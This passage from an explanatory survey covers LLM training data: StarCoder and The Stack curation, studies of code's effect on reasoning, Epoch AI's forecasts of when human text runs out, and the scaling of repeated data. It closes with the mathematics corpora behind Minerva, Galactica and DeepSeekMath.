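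BigCode trained its StarCoder models on The Stack and later built a larger dataset, The Stack v2, from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) document the later stages. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) gives the size of the full Stack v2.

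| Stage | The Stack and StarCoder | The Stack v2 and StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 92.4 TB | 67.5 TB |
| About 30 popular languages, any licence | 29.6 TB | – |
| After licence filtering | 3.1 TB | – |
| After removal of near copies | 1.45 TB | 6.5 TB |
| After quality filters and trimming | 0.8 TB | 1.9 TB |
| Distinct tokens for training | About 230 billion | 913 billion |

The columns are only roughly comparable. StarCoder's 0.8 TB comes from a later version of The Stack with more programming languages, and it includes about 130 GB of commits, issues and notebooks. The figure of 230 billion tokens follows from Lozhkov and colleagues' statement that the second training set was four times the size of the first.

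Removing near copies mattered a great deal. The team used MinHash, as developers of web datasets do, and removed 39% of the permissively licensed files and 54% of their volume. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on four versions of the Python data, using the same number of tokens each time. The figures are pass@100 scores on HumanEval.

| Python files | Near copies kept | Near copies removed |
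|---|---|---|
| Any licence | 36.7% | 44.0% |
| Permissive licences only | 27.2% | 37.0% |

After training, the researchers discovered that some of the files contained HumanEval problems. When they removed those files and trained again, the scores hardly changed (from 37.0% to 36.0% and from 44.0% to 45.5%), so leaked answers do not explain the gains.

The table also shows that training only on permissively licensed code lowered the score by about 7 points after deduplication. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone copy and modify code with few conditions. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Kocetkov and colleagues left out copyleft code because copyleft advocates had objected strongly to its use in training. However, they excluded more code because its licence status was unclear, since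 their software found no licence in 82% of repositories.

For The Stack v2, BigCode began accepting files without a licence, while still excluding files under copyleft or commercial licences. Part of the growth between the two versions therefore comes from this looser rule rather than from new code. BigCode also let developers withdraw their work. Before it trained StarCoder2, 91 users and organisations withdrew about 22,000 files from a collection of hundreds of millions. The legal position was still unsettled, and programmers had already sued GitHub over its coding assistant, Copilot.

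Quality filters for code differ from those for prose because many files in a repository are data, settings or machine output. For StarCoder, eighteen volunteers inspected samples of 300 file types and rejected 36 of the types. Filters removed about 98% of the volume of JSON files, which mostly store data. The StarCoder2 team kept each repository's files together so that the model could learn how one file uses functions from another. It also moved the middle part of some files to the end so that the model would learn to fill a gap between existing lines.

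StarCoderBase had 15.5 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, in more than four passes over its data. The largest StarCoder2 model, with 15 billion parameters, trained on 4.1 trillion tokens in about 4.5 passes. It matched or beat CodeLlama-34B, a Meta model more than twice its size. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, calls The Stack v2 the current industry standard.

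### Whether code improves reasoning outside programming

The popular claim that code made GPT-3.5 so much better than GPT-3 seems to be speculation, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) call it in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* It goes back to a December 2022 essay by Fu and Khot, who suggested that training on code was at least partly responsible for the newer models' ability to reason step by step. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data and usually change several things between versions, so it is hard to isolate the effect of code. Petty and colleagues point out that even an early experiment whose results favoured code trained its code model on about 42 billion tokens and its text-only models on only 26.5 billion.

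Better experiments train otherwise identical models on different shares of code. In the largest set, *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at the company Cohere trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. The text came from a cleaned public corpus without its GitHub and Stack Exchange portions, and most of the code came from The Stack. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, such as sentence completion and drawing inferences from a passage, and on two tests of factual knowledge.

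In the simplest experiment, six small models each trained on 200 billion tokens, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% were code and the rest text. The changes below are relative to the model without code.

| Share of code | Reasoning in language | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Gain roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Programming scores rose steadily with the share of code. At 25% code, reasoning improved slightly, but factual knowledge fell by the same amount.

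The paper's better-known figures, gains of 8.2% in reasoning and 4.2% in knowledge over text alone, come from a different training method, in which the team trained a model first on equal parts code and text and then on text with only 10% code. This suggests that code is more useful early in training, provided that plenty of text follows. Code also helped in a final stage of training on high-quality data, which raised reasoning scores by 3.6% when a fifth of the data was code but did not raise them when the data contained no code.

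Petty and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks. They trained models with 374 million parameters on a mix of C4 (whose rules had removed most code) and the GitHub files from The Pile. In one series, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less text. In the other, every model got 132 billion tokens of text plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They repeated each run with five random starting points.

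More code improved multi-digit arithmetic, with the benefit peaking at 40% to 50% code when the total amount of training data was fixed. It also helped the models turn sentences into logical formulas, including sentences with unfamiliar structures. But it hurt performance on general knowledge, word parts, implied meanings and turning active sentences into passive ones. Some of these losses appeared even when the amount of text stayed the same, so having less text cannot fully explain them. With the total fixed, the average effect across all the multiple-choice tasks was not statistically significant. Code mainly widened the spread of results across tasks, with clear gains on the tasks it helped most.

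*The Magic Correlations* (2026) found a similar split in models with a billion parameters. As the share of code rose from 25% to 45%, accuracy fell on two tests of everyday physical situations, HellaSwag and PIQA (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77). Accuracy on a test of social situations tended to rise (correlation of 0.51). According to the paper, results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

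Zhao and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the popular account, using a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. They separated standalone programs, without comments or explanations, from documents that mix code with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They then compared a model trained with the standalone programs to one trained with more of everything else in their place. The model trained with the programs was better at programming, as expected, but its mathematics scores were 14.4% lower overall, mostly because of hard problems and hardly at all because of primary-school ones. The researchers conclude that the gains other studies attribute to code come largely from the worked explanations around it.

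That explanation fits one of Aryabumi and colleagues' results. When they replaced 15% of a pure-code dataset with issues, notebooks and Stack Exchange threads, reasoning scores rose by 6.3% while programming scores fell by 9.4%. But Zhao and colleagues' design also puts code at a disadvantage in mathematics, because their corpus had a large mathematics section and the model without code therefore saw more mathematics as well as more prose. Petty and colleagues replaced code with ordinary web text, which contains little mathematics, and found that code helped with arithmetic. Code may well be better preparation for mathematics than a random web page but worse than a mathematics text.

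On this evidence, a moderate share of code slightly improves some kinds of reasoning and somewhat reduces factual knowledge. VentureBeat reported that Aryabumi and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models but could not afford to check. None of these experiments shows how code affects a model that later goes through long reinforcement learning, which is how developers now train models to reason. The account of GPT-3.5 could still be partly true, but nobody outside OpenAI has the data to test it.

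### Commits, issues and reviews

Programmers leave a more detailed public record of their work than people in most other professions. Besides the code itself, repositories record each saved change, called a commit, usually with a message that describes it. Issues are discussions of bugs and requests. In a pull request, a programmer proposes a change, and others comment on particular lines and ask for revisions before they accept or reject it. Many projects also include tests, which check whether the code works.

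GitHub gains more than 1 billion commits and 500 million merged pull requests a year, according to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on how training data shapes what models can do. The essay attributes language models' success at coding more to the volume of these records than to the tidy structure of programming problems. Its total of 28 million public repositories must be far too low or count something narrower, since Kocetkov and colleagues had downloaded 137 million by mid-2022.

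In the training data for the largest StarCoder2 model, for example, little of this record remains after preparation. The figures are from Lozhkov and colleagues, with some sources grouped.

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source files in 619 languages | 775 billion | 84.9% |
| Mathematics pages, arXiv papers and Wikipedia | 51 billion | 5.6% |
| Notebooks (code mixed with explanations and results) | 33 billion | 3.6% |
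| Pull requests | 20 billion | 2.1% |
| Documentation and Stack Overflow | 12 billion | 1.3% |
| Issues | 11 billion | 1.2% |
| Problem sets and compiled code | 12 billion | 1.3% |

The team started with about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million. It wrote each one out as a sequence of the title and description, the relevant parts of the original files, the changed lines, the reviewers' comments, later revisions and the outcome. By learning to predict these sequences, a model gets practice in turning a request into a change and spotting what a reviewer would object to.

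The filters removed pull requests by bots, those with unsuitable licences and every request that the project had not approved or merged. The last rule improves the average quality of the code but removes most examples of failed proposals. The team took source files only from the latest version of each repository's main branch. StarCoder had included commits, but only those that changed a single file.

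Even a complete repository leaves out much of how programmers wrote the code. A programmer may try three approaches, run the tests a dozen times and read half the project before making a ten-line change, but the commit contains only the change. Such records therefore include many correct answers and relatively few of the steps that led to them, which is a serious gap when training a model that has to work through a long task alone.

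The tests have turned out to be especially valuable. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex further on correct standalone functions and had it write 100 solutions to each HumanEval problem. Choosing the solution that the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5% of the problems, while choosing one that passed the tests solved 77.5%. Developers have since turned whole repositories into training tasks that tests can grade.

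### How much usable code exists

The Stack's figures allow a rough estimate of how much public code exists. Removing near copies from its 29.6 TB of files under any licence would leave about 13.7 TB, if near copies made up the same share as they did among permissively licensed files. The final code in The Stack v2 came to roughly 2.5 bytes per token, and at that rate 13.7 TB is about 5.5 trillion tokens. If quality filters and trimming removed 70% of that, as they did in The Stack v2, about 1.6 trillion tokens would remain.

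These figures cover popular languages in 2022, and programmers have published a great deal of code since. The estimate also excludes private repositories and doesn't account for licence restrictions, which would lower it considerably. Still, the usable public stock is probably a few trillion tokens at most, compared with the 15 trillion tokens of web text in FineWeb alone.

Current training runs can use all of that. With 20% code, the middle of the usual range, a run as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 32 trillion tokens would need 6.4 trillion tokens of code, or seven passes over StarCoder2's training set. Chinchilla needed only a fraction of one pass over its GitHub data. OpenAI may also have repeated code when training GPT-4. An unconfirmed leak, which Thompson (2023) reproduces, claimed that the model was trained for two epochs on text and four on code.

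Developers can exhaust the supply of public code, and licences bar them from using some of it. Adding more code to the training mixture still makes models better at programming, and developers have also used code to supplement a limited supply of prose.

### Code written by AI

AI now writes some of the code in new repositories, so they will not simply replenish the supply. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 GitHub report that programmers who used Copilot relied on it for 35% of their code in some languages. By January 2024, Copilot had more than 1.3 million paying subscribers. The 35% covers only Copilot users' code, whether or not it became public, so it is not the share of AI-written code on GitHub. It also predates coding agents that write and submit whole changes, and the share in new public code is probably much higher now.

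AI-written code is hard to filter out. StarCoder2's developers removed machine-generated files partly by looking for phrases such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines. Older software tools often add such notices, but a programmer who accepts an AI assistant's suggestion has no reason to. The Stack v2 draws on a snapshot from September 2023, so it contains less AI-written code than a new collection would.

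AI-written code can be good training data. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of a pure-code dataset with formally verified synthetic Python solutions, and scores rose by 9% in language reasoning and 45% in programming. But unchecked AI-written code in public repositories may repeat an earlier model's mistakes, and even correct code may add little to what earlier models had already learned. The number of new files on GitHub is therefore an increasingly poor measure of how much new human-written code developers can collect.

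## 2022–2024: Forecasts of when human text would run out

The Chinchilla rule meant that larger training runs would need much more text, so in 2022 researchers began to ask how much text existed. Forecasting when it will run out requires estimating both the supply and how fast training runs will grow. Between 2022 and 2024, the best-known estimate of the supply rose about thirtyfold, but the predicted date moved only four years, from 2024 to 2028.

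### Nostalgebraist's argument

In July 2022, four months after the Chinchilla paper, a writer using the name nostalgebraist published *chinchilla's wild implications* on the discussion site LessWrong. The post argued that data had replaced model size as the main constraint on language models. According to the Chinchilla formula, developers who kept training on the usual 300 billion tokens had little left to gain from adding parameters.

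With the published constants, the predicted loss for a model trained on that much text is 1.941 even if it has infinitely many parameters, slightly above the 1.937 predicted for Chinchilla.

The obvious remedy was more data, but little more seemed to be available. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary of the post, the stock of high-quality text would support a compute-optimal model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would have 112 billion parameters, train on 2.2 trillion tokens and use about two and a half times Chinchilla's compute.

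The replication *Chinchilla Scaling* notes that nostalgebraist relied on the original constants, which fit the experiments poorly. With the replication's constants, the infinitely large model would reach a loss of 1.949 and Chinchilla 1.974, so a large enough model could outperform Chinchilla without more data. That model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. Adding data was still the more efficient way to improve a model in 2022, but increasing size alone could help more than the original constants implied.

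### Epoch AI's 2022 forecast

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, predicted in November 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and all other text between 2030 and 2050 (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?*).

They defined high-quality text as writing that had already passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, editing by Wikipedia's volunteers or upvotes from readers. They estimated how much existed by looking at The Pile and the datasets used to train Chinchilla and PaLM, a Google model. About half of the text came from the web and social sites, and most of the rest was books, papers, code and news. The accompanying paper by Villalobos and colleagues directly estimates the amount of text in three of these sources.

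| Source | Words | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.6 to 1.8 trillion | 10 to 30 million digital books of 100,000 words, averaged with an estimate from publishing rates |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 to 1 trillion | Up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words |
| Public code | 0.3 to 4.2 trillion | 21 to 65 TB on GitHub, about a quarter of it source code |

The team assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a good corpus and scaled up their total to get an estimate of 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. That is about 11 trillion tokens, though the group later gave the figure as 10 trillion. The largest training dataset already had 2 trillion words.

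The researchers projected demand in two ways. For one projection, they extended the historical trend, in which datasets doubled about every 16 months. For the other, they used a forecast of available compute to calculate the compute-optimal amount of data. The table gives the median year in which each stock would run out, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Stock | Historical trend | Compute-based |
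|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

Villalobos and colleagues combined five very different methods to estimate the amount of low-quality text, so their estimates ranged from 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. One method started from the growth of Common Crawl, and another from the share of all human speech that passes through a digital device. The researchers thought a single rich company could probably obtain about 100 trillion words, but that reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort that included recording people's calls and messages.

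The date for high-quality text looks slightly early even on the paper's own figures. At one doubling every 16 months, growing from 2 trillion to 9 trillion words takes almost three years, until the summer of 2025. The assumption about proportions was a bigger weakness. The team derived the total from books, papers and code and counted only enough web text to balance them, so the estimate left out nearly all of the web, however good its pages were.

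The researchers called their assumptions unrealistic because these ruled out major advances in using data efficiently. They put the chance that a lack of data would markedly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of Epoch AI staff.

### Why the estimate rose

In 2023, the RefinedWeb team showed that carefully filtered web text could match curated text, so developers no longer needed books and papers in fixed proportion to web pages. In their 2024 summary, Villalobos and colleagues say this finding raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold. They attribute a further two- to fivefold increase to evidence that developers can train on the same text more than once.

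Together, these changes would raise the original 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The 2024 estimate is 300 trillion, so some of the increase must come from the new method of measuring the web.

### How much repeated text is worth

Before 2023, most developers trained for about one epoch, except on small, favoured sources such as Wikipedia, and some researchers advised against repeating data at all. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much repetition hurts performance. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and were trained for up to 1,500 epochs, mostly on text from C4. The team made each smaller dataset a subset of the larger ones so that differences in content would not skew the comparison.

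In the main experiment, the researchers fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, and varied how many were unique. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, processed 178 billion tokens in each run. Four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a loss on unseen text only 0.5% higher than a single pass over 178 billion. A model half that size showed no significant drop in performance on 19 language tasks with up to about four passes. But with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training.

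The team then extended the Chinchilla formula. They replaced the number of training tokens, D, with an effective number, D′, which is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. They assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what remains to be learned from a token each time it processes it, so each pass is worth a constant fraction of the previous one. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which is approximately:

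D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs.
- R* determines how quickly repeated text loses its value. The team fitted it to 182 of the runs and got 15.4.

When R is small, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), so repeated text counts almost as much as new text. As R grows, D′ approaches U × (1 + R*), or 16.4 times the unique text, and further passes add almost nothing. The values below are calculated from the formula.

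| Epochs | Equivalent fresh text (multiple of U) | Value of the last epoch relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |

The journal version (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extended formula explains 78% of the variation in loss across these runs, compared with 14% for the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new. The comparison leaves out most of the runs in which extra epochs or parameters increased the loss, because the extended formula cannot represent such increases.

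The researchers applied the same reasoning to parameters, since a model far too large for its dataset also wastes capacity. The constant for parameters was only 5.3, so extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra epochs. They recommend that a developer with limited text spend most additional compute on more epochs. To test this, they trained two models on the same 25 billion unique tokens with the same compute. The model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs and reached a loss of 2.376, while the model with 6.3 billion trained for 9.7 epochs and reached a lower loss of 2.359.

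Meta made the opposite choice with Galactica, training a 120-billion-parameter model for science for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. The developers stopped when the loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar but temporary rises in their own runs. Their formula predicts better results from a model with 40 billion parameters trained for almost 13 epochs, although they caution that they fitted it to web text and Galactica's corpus was mostly scientific.

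Many languages are already short of text. After filtering, a public web corpus may hold only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. With that much English text, the compute-optimal model for a single epoch had a loss of 8.10. Using roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs lowered the loss to 3.72 but required an enormous amount of compute.

The pattern also held on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus. But Muennighoff and colleagues repeated whole datasets, whereas developers often repeat a small part many times. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made models significantly worse. The largest models Muennighoff's team trained were also small by current standards, and researchers have since proposed other scaling laws for scarce data.

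### Code as a substitute for prose

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether code could make up for a shortage of natural-language text. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the text with Python from The Stack. Replacing up to half of the text did not lower the average score on 19 language tasks, but scores fell quickly beyond that. Two tasks, including one that involved turning structured data into sentences, improved as soon as the mixture contained any code.

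"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" concludes that a developer could double the available data with code and then train for four epochs, which gives eight times as many tokens with little loss in quality. Under the paper's own formula, the gain is closer to 7.5 times. The paper also averages its results over 19 tasks, which may hide losses in particular skills. Aryabumi and colleagues later found that factual knowledge fell as the share of code rose.

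The supply of code limits this method more severely, because a few trillion tokens of usable public code could double a small corpus but not a 100-trillion-token corpus.

Relaxing the filters also yields more text. The team found that training about twice on the quarter of C4 most similar to Wikipedia improved scores, but that removing duplicates and training four times on the remaining text did not. They recommend strict filtering only for noisy corpora.

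### The supply in Epoch AI's 2024 model

Epoch AI's 2024 model starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many pages Google lists by choosing 100 words, measuring how common each one was in RefinedWeb, and looking up how many results Google reported for it. If a word appears on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index has about 250 billion pages. The median estimate from the 100 words was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. By comparison, Common Crawl has about 75 billion distinct addresses.

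The average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

- 250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes = 1.75 × 10^15 bytes
- 1.75 × 10^15 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper estimates the stock as a probability distribution with a median of 510 trillion tokens. To get the effective stock, the researchers assumed that 10% to 40% of the text is good enough to use and that repetition makes it worth three to five times as much. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives that value for three to six epochs of training.

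- Low: 510 trillion × 10% × 3 ≈ 150 trillion tokens
- High: 510 trillion × 40% × 5 ≈ 1,000 trillion tokens

The published estimate of the stock of human text is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 32 trillion training tokens are about a tenth of that estimate.

The usable share is probably the most debatable part of the estimate. Common Crawl's 75 billion addresses would hold about 130 trillion tokens at the same average length, and about 45% of its pages are in English. DCLM-Baseline, an English corpus, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or around 6% of Common Crawl's English total. Filtering the whole indexed web that strictly would leave about 33 trillion tokens before repetition, less than the 51 trillion at the low end of Epoch AI's range. Looser filters would leave more text, but its quality would be somewhat lower.

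The web may not grow fast enough to help much. Villalobos and colleagues found no steady growth in Google's index over the previous decade, even though the number of internet users rose about 1.8% a year. Pages may be disappearing about as fast as people create them, since most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year. Google may also drop less useful pages to keep its index manageable.

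### Demand and the predicted date

The researchers again combined two projections of demand. One extrapolated the growth of the largest training datasets, which had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The other used the Chinchilla rule, D = √(20C/6), to calculate dataset size, D, from expected training compute, C.

According to the group's summary, the stock is large enough for a compute-optimal model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a level they expected developers to reach in 2028. The rule gives:

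D = √(20 × 5 × 10^28 / 6) ≈ 4.1 × 10^14

That is about 410 trillion tokens for a model with 20 trillion parameters, somewhat more than the central estimate of the stock. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the difference is only four months.

The combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in early 2024, and a run that used the entire estimated stock of 300 trillion would be 20 times larger. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, they will reach that size in 3.4 years, or around autumn 2027. The low and high ends of the stock estimate, 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, move the date to mid-2026 and early 2029 respectively. The later years in the published interval therefore depend mostly on demand growing more slowly than it had.

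Overtraining would exhaust the supply of human text sooner. With compute fixed, multiplying the number of tokens per parameter by k multiplies the data needed by the square root of k. Fivefold overtraining thus requires 2.2 times as much data and brings the date forward by about 11 months. Hundredfold overtraining requires ten times as much and brings it forward by about two and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues give dates of 2027 for the fivefold case and 2025 for the hundredfold case. They considered such high ratios because a profit-seeking developer in their model would sometimes choose them, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. Llama 3 70B was already overtrained about tenfold.

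Errors in the supply estimate matter much less than their size suggests. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, twice as much text lasts only ten months longer:

log(2) / log(2.4) ≈ 0.79 years

On the same basis, the thirtyfold increase in the estimated amount of text since 2022 delays the date it runs out by 3.9 years, which is almost exactly how far the median date moved. If only a quarter of the estimated text is usable, it runs out about 19 months sooner.

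### Private text, images and video

The 300 trillion tokens cover only public text. Villalobos and colleagues also made rough estimates of other kinds of data, before adjusting for quality or repetition. They counted each image or second of video as 30 tokens of text, a compromise between one estimate that an image contains at least as much information as three tokens of text and the hundreds of tokens that image models often use per image.

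| Kind of data | Estimated stock (tokens or equivalent) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Closed platforms | 760 trillion | Posts on large social networks, scaled up by their share of web traffic |
| Instant messages | Over 1,000 trillion | 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps |
| Images | A few hundred trillion | About 2 trillion photographs a year for ten years |
| Video | About 1,000 trillion | 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute, scaled up to other sites |

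These figures are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, and some of the arithmetic is imprecise. For example, the estimate for messages converts 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but a token is shorter than a word, so the correct figure is about seven. The stated inputs for video give roughly 4,000 trillion tokens, although much of a video's useful content may be in its speech, which amounts to no more than four or five tokens a second.

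Adding text from closed platforms and messages to web text could bring the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens. According to Villalobos and colleagues, this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, even if developers overcame the privacy and access problems. They also expect social media posts to be less useful than web pages.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* is more optimistic about other media, and suggests that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data. It estimates a total equivalent to between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. If the amount of data used for training grows 2.4-fold a year, tripling the supply would delay the point at which it runs out by 15 months, and training would reach the high end of that range about four and a half years after the low end.

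Astronomy and genomics produce data equivalent to roughly a million trillion tokens, far more than people write. Most of it is repetitive or noisy, and Villalobos and colleagues could not tell whether it would help a language model.

### Progress after the text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues do not think AI progress has to stop when developers have used all public text. One option is to keep enlarging the model on a fixed dataset, which they call undertraining. They calculate that this could improve a model as much as up to 100 times more compute would with unlimited data, but it would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Progress would slow down over three to six years and then level off.

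In the replication's version of the Chinchilla formula, a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens has a size penalty of about 0.013 and a data penalty of about 0.011. Adding parameters can remove only the size penalty, so the gain from a larger model is limited.

Muennighoff and colleagues' results suggest that undertraining would help much less. In their formula, a model's effective size can never exceed 6.3 times the compute-optimal size for its dataset, however many parameters it has. This limits the improvement to the equivalent of about five times more compute, instead of 100. Both figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller.

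Villalobos and colleagues placed more hope in synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data, and using data more efficiently. They cited an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Datasets were growing at a similar rate, so these improvements could offset the shortage if most of them came from better use of data, but nobody had measured what share did. They were less hopeful about more careful data selection, because the gains in published experiments had been modest.

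They expected at least some of these efforts to succeed, mainly because developers had spent far less on data than on compute and would spend more once data became scarce. This economic argument is reasonable but much less detailed than their model of supply and demand, and they acknowledge that their case for alternative sources is mostly qualitative. As of 2024, synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming.

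## From 2022: Mathematics and scientific papers

Scientific papers seemed an obvious remedy for a shortage of good text because experts write and review them. Epoch AI counted them as high-quality text in its 2022 forecast. That year Google and Meta each trained a large model on technical writing, and both models beat much larger general models on mathematics problems. Mathematics then moved ahead of the other sciences, mostly because developers found large amounts of it on ordinary web pages and had models write more. Papers have been harder to use, and models have learned less from unedited papers than the papers' reputation suggests.

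### Minerva and Galactica

Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, its general-purpose model, on technical text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 38.5 billion tokens, with 17.5 billion from mathematical web pages and 21 billion from arXiv, a site where researchers post their papers. Each source supplied 47.5% of the training data, and general text supplied the other 5%. The team chose web pages that used MathJax, a program that displays equations in browsers, and when cleaning the pages kept the formulas in LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to type them.

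The main test was MATH, a set of 12,000 competition-style school problems. An answer counts as correct if the final result is right, regardless of the reasoning.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the last column, the model wrote 64 or 256 solutions to each problem and the researchers took the most common answer. This voting works because correct answers agree, while wrong ones tend to differ from one another. The largest model trained on only 26 billion tokens, so it did not finish one pass over either source. Its gains were uneven. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, it scored 58.8% without voting, only slightly above PaLM's 56.5%.

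Meta trained *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) from scratch, almost entirely on scientific material. Its corpus contained 106 billion tokens, of which 83% came from papers and most of the rest from code, encyclopedias, textbooks and databases of molecules and proteins. The corpus covered 48 million papers but included only the abstracts for about 40 million of them. The team made each digit, each letter of a DNA sequence and each amino acid in a protein a separate token, and put special markers around citations so the model could learn which paper a passage would cite.

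The largest Galactica model, with 120 billion parameters, correctly wrote out 68.2% of 434 well-known equations when given their names, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. On MATH it scored 20.4%, which was well below Minerva's score but more than twice that of PaLM, a model with more than four times as many parameters. On a test of biomedical facts it scored 8.0%, slightly below GPT-3's 8.4%.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the papers. Taylor and colleagues had also included 358 million tokens of example tasks, some of them worked mathematics problems, in the training data, and they acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of these tasks from that of the scientific text. The protein results also suggest that the model relied heavily on similarity to proteins in its training data. As the model grew from 1.3 billion to 120 billion parameters, perplexity (the exponential of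 the loss) fell from 15.8 to 5.5 on a random sample of proteins it had not trained on, but only from 17.6 to 17.3 on proteins unlike any in the training data.

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica in November 2022 and withdrew it within days, after users posted examples of confident, well-formatted scientific text that was false. A model trained on papers learns to write like a scientist, but the training rewards only likely text, whether or not it is true. There were signs of this problem in the paper's own results, where Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. OPT, Meta's general model, scored 21%. Galactica's score was better but still poor, and Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad training data could not be the only reason models do badly on the test.

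### Recovering mathematics from Common Crawl

Minerva's web pages were a small part of the mathematics online. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek searched for the rest.

1. The team trained a fastText classifier on 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical pages, and 500,000 other pages.
2. It used the classifier to rank 40 billion deduplicated pages from Common Crawl and kept the best 40 billion tokens.
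3. It grouped the crawl by website and treated a site as mathematical if the classifier had already picked out more than 10% of its pages.
4. It marked the mathematical sections of those sites by hand and added the pages that the classifier had missed to its examples.
5. It trained a new classifier on the larger set of examples and searched again.

After four rounds, the team had collected 35.5 million pages containing 120 billion tokens, almost seven times as many as Minerva's web portion. The team stopped there because the third round had already found about 98% of this data. Fewer than one in a thousand of the deduplicated pages entered the corpus.

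The researchers compared corpora by training the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on each one for a further 150 billion tokens. The number of passes in the table is calculated from the corpus sizes.

| Corpus | Tokens | Passes | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile (over 85% arXiv) | 8.9 billion | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| ArXiv-RedPajama (all arXiv) | 28.0 billion | 5.4 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
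| OpenWebMath (web) | 13.6 billion | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 (web, arXiv and code) | 51.9 billion | 2.9 | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus (web) | 120.2 billion | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% |

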